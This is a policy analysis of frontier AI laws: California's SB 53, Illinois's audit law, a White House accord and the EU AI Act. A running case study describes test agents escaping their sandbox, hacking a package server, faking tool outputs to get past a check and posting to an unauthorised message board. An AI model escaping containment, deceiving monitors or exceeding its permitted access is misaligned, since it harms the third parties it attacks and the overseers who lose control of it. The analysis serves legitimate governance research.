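| Publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | On release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Large developers only |
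| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | Large frontier developers | On release, as above | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers only |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Continuously | Large developers only |
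| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Continuously | No, but employees can sue |

The release and incident duties apply to particular models, while the other duties apply to the company at all times. This is close to the intermediate step that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, in which a model triggers the law and the duties fall on the company. But the company's framework only has to cover its frontier models. If an agent built on a smaller model broke into a hospital's computer systems, the Act would encourage but not require the developer to report it.

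Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fines. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined, though fines for several violations could add up to more.

The public sees only part of what developers produce. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe and justify what they removed. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The Act does not require developers to notify the victims of an incident.

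The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report evidence of a violation, or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. The rules apply to general-purpose models of any size if the employer is a frontier developer.

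In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. At OpenAI, the staff who responded to the network scan in June might well have qualified, but a researcher who noticed agents' notes on the package server might not, because managing such risks may not have been part of the job. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a suspected breach of the Act, but it is harder for them to safely report a danger that breaks no law.

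### Trust but verify

After his 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the report's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53.

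*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind the law with what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may act only after serious harm has occurred. Because frontier developers have much of the relevant expertise, the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check whether the developers' claims are true and their precautions work.

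The version of SB 53 that passed lets the state punish developers for false statements but gives it few ways to discover them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what legislators removed to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries. The Act gives no agency the power to inspect a laboratory or test a model, so the state would have to rely on whistleblowers, outside researchers or its general powers of investigation to find a false statement.

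The Carnegie report recommends that California improve its capacity to evaluate models and assess developers, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and develop a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. The state must also decide how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to prioritize. The writers know the subject from several sides, though not all are disinterested. One now works at OES and another at Anthropic, and Ball was on the advisory group before he joined OpenAI.

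### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

The reporting duty applies only to frontier models, and the two models in the breach may not have qualified. The Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch's speculative estimate put the earlier GPT-5 below that threshold, and a model halfway through its training might not count yet. If both models did qualify, the breach was reportable as long as it met any one of the four parts of the Act's definition of a critical safety incident.

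The first part covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury. The breach is not reported to have injured anyone, so it does not meet this part, regardless of which files the agents reached.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The breach resembles two of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The natural reading is that such a risk materialises only when harm on that scale occurs, and the known damage is far smaller.

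**Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the Act's loss-of-control provision, too, requires death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says it also covers major property damage, but those words are not in the Act.

The fourth part covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, but no one has to come to harm.

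SB 53's exclusion for certain evaluations probably does not exempt the breach by OpenAI's models, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion appears to cover tests of whether agents would deceive their developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking.

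The other conditions are harder to meet. The agents faked tool outputs, which is evidence of deception, but these were small trials aimed at a check that OpenAI had not set up. The agents got past the real controls by exploiting software flaws, which is not deception in the ordinary sense. The message board was unauthorised, but OpenAI's staff could read it.

The scale and speed of the whole attack could support a claim of increased catastrophic risk, but the wording seems to require that the deception itself show the increase. The fourth part therefore probably does not cover the breach, although a lawyer could reasonably argue that it does.

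At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their long reports 16 days later, including the finding about faked outputs. OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Few people would want every incident to be reportable, but OES's statement does not explain why an attack of this size should be exempt.

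A wider definition would also have helped with other cases. If a 15-day deadline had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it two weeks before it told Australia. But under SB 53 the report would have gone to California, which might or might not have passed it on to the victim.

### Toner's claim about disclosure

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Toner wrote that no current policy for managing frontier AI risks would have required anyone to alert the public or even a government body. For California, she was right about the public, because OpenAI would have reported the breach confidentially even if it had met SB 53's definition. She was probably right about the government too, though the fourth part of the definition leaves some doubt. Her claim also covers the European Union's rules, which have a separate test for serious incidents.

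Toner uses the case to argue that policy focuses too much on release dates. The White House had begun to expect safety tests before a model goes on general sale, but by then the company may already be using its most advanced systems internally. She compares frontier developers with chemical plants, large financial firms and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, all of which face oversight of their internal operations as well as of what they sell.

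SB 53 does a little to address the risk from internal use. Large developers must describe how they manage that risk and send OES summaries of their assessments. Toner's criticism still applies to much of the Act, because the developer chooses how to assess the risk and can propose its own timetable for the summaries. The Act also does not define internal use, so a developer could argue that running a model in a test does not count, just as OpenAI could argue that a test is not deployment under its own framework.

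Her simplest proposal is to test a company's best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter, using the tests now run before release. The government would then learn sooner what those models can do. This would have been of limited help in July, when the danger came from the test itself and the main failure was in how OpenAI contained it. Running hacking tests more often in a poorly sealed environment could even create more chances for an escape.

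Two of her longer-term ideas fit the breach better. One draws on large banks, where government supervisors called resident examiners work inside the bank's offices. The other draws on biological laboratories, which must meet stricter containment standards for more dangerous organisms. An examiner at OpenAI might have asked why tests were about to resume two days after agents took over a server. A containment standard could have barred the tests from using a package server with a route to the internet.

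### Enforcement so far

Within six weeks of the Act taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High in hacking. The group claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

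OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and expert opinion. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

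The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the allegation remains unproven. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. It might also have to decide which document contained the promise, because OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the framework it wrote to meet its legal duties.

The Hugging Face breach brought a stronger response. By early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He argued that developers have a moral and legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His announcement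 refers to California's laws in general and does not name SB 53. OpenAI said that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

Bonta then sued OpenAI. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported on 16 November that he blames the breach on the company's lack of safeguards. SB 53 covers that accusation only in part, because it contains no general duty to have good safeguards. Under the Act, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, misled people about it or failed to make a required report. He may find it easier to bring a claim under other laws.

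Attorneys general in states without a frontier safety law have already looked to such laws. In a letter of 3 August (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026), Iowa's attorney general and 14 others told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They demanded that it preserve its records and asked it to stop advanced hacking tests until it showed it could run them safely. The request to stop testing goes further than anything SB 53 authorises, though the letter alone did not oblige OpenAI to comply.

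### The problem of self-written rules

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low bar. He said developers must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, be honest about it and follow it until they change it. Before the bill passed, the Assembly committee also said that it prescribed no particular standards. ARI is therefore right, in California's case, that no law in force requires adequate safety practices. The Act's introductory findings state that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but legislators did not make due care a legal duty.

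The Act may also reward vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model passes a specified hacking test, while another promises that senior managers will consider appropriate safeguards. If both models pass the test and both developers continue training, only the first developer has clearly broken its framework. It could protect itself next time by copying the second developer's wording. The Act would allow this as long as the developer published the change and a justification, which nobody has to approve.

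Supporters can reply that a law with fixed technical standards might have made the wrong ones mandatory, and that disclosure produces the knowledge needed to write better rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build that evidence without halting a valuable technology. This argument has some merit, since outsiders can compare published frameworks, and the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because it could check the company's conduct against a public document.

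The reply is less convincing on incidents, where evidence matters most. The public and legislators learned what they know about the Hugging Face breach from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A law meant to gather evidence should define incidents broadly enough to include near misses and attacks that injure nobody. Legislators narrowed the bill's definition before passing it, perhaps because they expected reports to burden or embarrass companies. But a confidential report of a few paragraphs is a small burden compared with an audit.

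OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. In August, it proposed that developers monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin describes OpenAI as a former opponent of the Act. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious about OpenAI's earlier position, noting that the company warned Newsom against fragmented state rules in a 2025 letter that did not mention SB 53. OpenAI's proposed standard would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that damaged another company's systems without exposing anything confidential.

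On 18 November, Newsom proposed going further than SB 53. His recommendations, summarised in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would have the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also expand incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown and allow limits on recursive self-improvement. These changes would answer much of the criticism that companies write their own rules, but they are recommendations for now, so developers' duties under SB 53 remain the same.

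## Independent audits, from Illinois law to the White House accord

Illinois has enacted an audit requirement like the one California's legislators removed from SB 53. From 2028, large frontier developers that operate in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. In September 2026, six AI companies also promised President Trump that they would use external auditors, but the promise is not legally binding. Either arrangement could help with a weakness in SB 53, which lets California punish developers for false statements but gives it few ways to discover them.

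### What an auditor can check

An auditor can ask whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether that framework is good enough, or how the developer's models behave. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to pause tests after a break-in on a test server until staff have explained the break-in. To check compliance, an auditor would read the incident logs and emails and interview the people on call. This requires access to records and staff, but fairly little knowledge of AI.

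To judge adequacy, the auditor would have to decide whether that promise is enough or whether the developer should also disconnect the server from the internet. That requires a standard, and the field has not agreed on one. According to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a state register of AI auditors for this reason, calling it "premature." A supporter of the register replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. The comparison partly supports the Chamber's position, because financial auditors work from detailed accounting rules that have no equivalent yet in AI safety.

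An auditor examines a model's behaviour by running it, as OpenAI did when it tested whether Astra would attack off-limits targets. Such a test can reveal dangers missing from the company's documents. But the result applies only to the version and set-up tested, and developers change their models often.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The act has the same thresholds as California's SB 53 and most of the same duties. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But both laws define an incident the same way, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report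 the Hugging Face breach in Illinois either.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

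Some law firms describe the audit as broader than it is. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), like Latham & Watkins, presents it as a check on compliance with the whole Act. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could still look at how a developer handles incidents, because the framework must describe this and the developer must follow its framework.

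The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its framework and given them enough power to do so. This part of the audit is the most relevant to the Hugging Face breach, because the main failure concerned who could have kept OpenAI's tests off after agents took over a server, and what that person knew.

The Act requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend better ways to comply. It does not require the auditor to judge whether a framework is adequate. If a framework requires managers only to consider appropriate safeguards, the auditor can confirm that they met and considered some without having to report that the safeguards were poor.

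The Act gives auditors fairly generous access. They may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. But the developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor who cannot keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

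Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report with its own redactions, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even when officials ask for the report, the Act seems to entitle them only to a redacted version. But another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from the public records law, so legislators may have expected the state to obtain some by other means.

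A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, which is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the duty covers. A bad audit carries no fine, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own framework, a violation that carries the same fines. This improves on California's SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to look for such evidence.

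Developers may have trouble finding auditors. Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to shrink the pool considerably in the short term, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

### Auditors in California and New York

California regulates the auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them that take account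 of conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to undergo audits. Senator Jerry McNerney's office called the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in its press release announcing the signing of his bill. A developer might volunteer because an audit could help it in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under the state's standards is relevant to the case but does not decide it.

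The bill originally offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a designated private body had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The enacted law has no such commission and instead requires the agency to convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

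The second law concerns auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must turn down work if a financial or other relationship is likely to impair their independence. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

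Legislators weakened one of AB 1405's rules on auditor independence. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Auditors who hope to join a developer soon after auditing it therefore have a reason to be lenient.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds as the other two states. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins notes that the developer writes this policy itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the New York and California laws as regimes in which developers assess and disclose their own risks, and describes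 independent verification as the next phase.

Congress has not followed Illinois in requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Several bipartisan bills would do so, but none has become law, according to a November overview by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four points of the two-page document:

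1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. Companies also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

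The accord goes further than the Illinois law in one respect, because its auditors should check whether a developer's controls work, while Illinois auditors check whether the developer kept to its framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass an Illinois audit, but if its agents kept escaping their test environment, an honest auditor under the accord would have to report that its controls had failed.

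The companies agreed to a timetable when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

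The companies thus gave themselves four weeks to hire auditors, whom Latham & Watkins considers to be in short supply. The auditors may also start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the first board review could take place before any auditor has finished an assessment. The early dates are still useful because outsiders will soon be able to ask each company whether it has hired auditors.

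| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Auditors; no developer has to hire one | Developers above the same thresholds, but with no audit duty | The six signatories |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | No audit required | The developer |
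| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | SB 813 grants none | No audit required | No right of access reported |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Verification organisations report yearly to the state on their methods and funding | No audit required | No duty to publish reported |
| Sanction | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Auditors can lose their designation or registration | None for going without an audit | None |

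Supporters of the accord, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, see it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord itself says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

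The main criticism of the White House accord is that nobody can enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms.

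Pascal's "only" may be too strong, since companies sometimes keep voluntary promises, and keeping one costs less commercially when six rivals make it together. But this works only if each company can see that the others are keeping theirs. Without a duty to publish audit results, a company that hired a serious auditor could not tell whether its competitors had hired lenient ones. The accord might also have some indirect legal force, because a signatory that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its controls could arguably breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

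Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do the work could bring it business. Her question is still fair, because the signatories may choose their auditors before any public body has set criteria for auditors, and California's criteria are not due until 2028.

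Other voluntary texts are looser still. On 4 December King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon present. The principles state that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but The National reports that they are not intended to shape future regulation. The Paris call for AI safety and security, which six governments and ten AI companies have backed, does commit signatories to allow some independent testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but Google and Meta had not when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It was also unclear then how anyone would enforce the commitments.

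### What METR and Redwood could see

An outside examiner's conclusions depend heavily on the terms of access, as the investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research were able to trace how the attack developed from the transcripts and messages that OpenAI gave them. Although OpenAI controlled their access, the investigation still had value, because they published findings that embarrassed the company.

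However, Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, writes in Hindustan Times that the investigators struggled to get the full dataset and could not query the model involved. A transcript records only what a model did once. With access to the model, the investigators could have rerun the task with one change, such as an explicit instruction to stay within bounds, to see whether the agents still broke out. OpenAI ran experiments of this kind after the breach, but the investigators could not repeat them.

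Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how its staff handled the incident, so they studied the models' behaviour closely but barely examined the organisation, where the evidence of fault is strongest.

Press reports supplied some of the missing information. According to Duball's summary, the *New York Times* found that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the breach. Company emails showed executives calling for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. This makes it more plausible that haste contributed to the breach, though it does not show why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. An Illinois auditor assessing internal controls could reasonably ask for such emails, whereas the METR and Redwood investigators had no legal right to ask for anything.

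### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier developers permanently host embedded evaluators, outsiders with standing access to the company. Shora compares this with the continuous scrutiny in banking and health care, and the proposal resembles the resident bank examiners that Toner suggested as a model. OpenAI began a version of it in November with four outside organisations.

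The main advantage of having an evaluator present throughout the year, rather than an annual audit, is timing. OpenAI's agents first left notes on the package server on 12 May, and the company resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, 56 days later. An evaluator who was there throughout could have asked about the notes in May. An auditor who visited on one random day of the year would have had about a 15% chance of arriving during those 56 days. A thorough annual audit would also review past records, but a breach might already have happened by then.

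An embedded evaluator might not have been enough, though, without the power to stop a test or warn anyone outside the company. OpenAI's own staff saw the notes in May and the network scan in June, and the tests continued. Embedded evaluators would be more useful with a guaranteed route to the board or a regulator, and a right to have their warnings answered before testing resumes.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objects that private auditors such as METR have conflicts of interest. Shora agrees that the arrangement is prone to such conflicts, and adds that even an independent auditor sees only what the company allows.

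The problem is partly commercial. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor with four of them as equal clients would lose a quarter of its income from that work by offending one. Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on the result, but a developer in either state can hire a different auditor next time. Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the developer for access, and may soften a report to keep that access. Evaluators who spend months working alongside a company's staff could also come to share the staff's assumptions.

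Shora proposes giving auditors continuous access that the company cannot withdraw, during laboratory tests and after release, because models can behave differently in the real world. She also wants legal deadlines for reporting incidents, disclosure of serious near misses, and penalties for companies that hide failures. She recommends more research on propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Such research would help auditors with cases like the Medicare breach, in which the agent had no instruction to attack anything.

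Guaranteeing evaluators access would most directly address their dependence on the developer. A law would need an exception for evaluators who leaked secrets or stole model weights, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when the exception applied. Otherwise a developer could use a security complaint to remove a critic.

Shora also argues that embedded evaluation should not remain a private arrangement between large AI companies and non-profits, even if changing that requires significant government investment. Public evaluators would not depend on developers for income. Trump is doubtful, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The UK's AISI shows that a government body can do this work, though its test in July shows that public evaluators make serious mistakes. A government that wants its companies to win a race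 with China may also not judge them neutrally.

Legislators could keep private auditors but stop companies from choosing their own. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering its Act. It could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the state agency assign an auditor to each developer. The developers would still pay, but they could not replace an auditor for being too strict. The agency would need enough expertise to choose well and could borrow California's criteria for verification organisations once those exist.

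## The European Union's rules for model providers

The European Union's AI Act gives officials powers over frontier developers that California's officials do not have under SB 53. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to test a developer's models itself, order a model off the market and fine the developer a share of its worldwide sales. It acts through its AI Office in Brussels. The rules apply to "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market, wherever they are based.

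### Two levels of duty

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, and cyber offence as examples. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attackers.

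Whether the stricter rules apply depends on a property of the model. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. In doing so, the Commission considers factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

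This reaches further than the American thresholds. By Epoch's speculative estimate, GPT-5 is above the European threshold and below the American one. Among the hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar would all have the Article 55 duties, because the Act has no revenue or spending test. Dogwood's open-weight model is too small to be presumed to have systemic risk, but the Commission could designate it as having such risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the Act's exemptions for open-source models exclude those with systemic risk, so Dogwood could not then avoid the duties by giving its weights away. A compute threshold is a rough measure, but the Commission's power to designate models makes up for some of its weaknesses.

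The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. For models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how to assess a systemic risk or when a safeguard is good enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A single such model brings a provider under the chapter, but the chapter's procedures apply to the whole company.

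A signatory must write a safety framework that includes the level of risk it will accept. It must give the framework to the AI Office and review it at least once a year. For each model, it must send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, normally before the model goes on the market. If those reasons stop being valid, it must update the report.

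The company must also decide who is responsible for systemic risk at each level, from the board and senior managers to the staff who monitor the risks and check the company's work. It must give these people enough money, staff and information to do the job. This part of the Code is the most relevant to the Hugging Face breach, because what some OpenAI staff knew about the message board apparently did not reach the people who led the response. A rule can require a company to put someone in charge of such a risk, but that person may still misjudge it.

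Like SB 53, the Code leaves developers to write their own frameworks. But in Europe the duty to mitigate risk comes from the Act, so a provider that faithfully follows a weak framework may still be breaking the law. ARI's claim that no law in force requires adequate safety practices is therefore hard to defend for the EU. ARI could reply that the Commission has not yet decided a case that shows what it considers adequate.

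**Serious incidents.** A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. The main difference from SB 53 is that a breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be. If they are right, Toner was mistaken when she wrote that no current policy would have required OpenAI to alert a government body. She was still right that none would have required it to alert the public, because providers send these reports to the authorities. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after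 rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them.

The Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies can expect more requests for information.

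Not signing the code of practice may also change what a company has to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a non-signatory's agents broke into another company and copied some code without doing further damage, the non-signatory could argue that it had nothing to report. A signatory would probably have to report the break-in within five days.

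### Powers and fines

The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). A regulation that took effect on 10 August covers the technical means of access to models and the choice of independent experts (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). It also lets a provider see the Commission's file and respond to preliminary findings.

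The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an invented provider with a turnover of €40 billion:

3% × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The maximum European fine is €1.2 billion, since that is more than €15 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whatever the developer's revenue. Even at one dollar to the euro, California would have to prove 1,200 violations to reach the European maximum.

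The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15% of that turnover, whereas SB 53 exempts developers of that size from fines. The fines of up to 7% of turnover mentioned in some press reports are for breaches of other parts of the AI Act, such as its bans on certain practices.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
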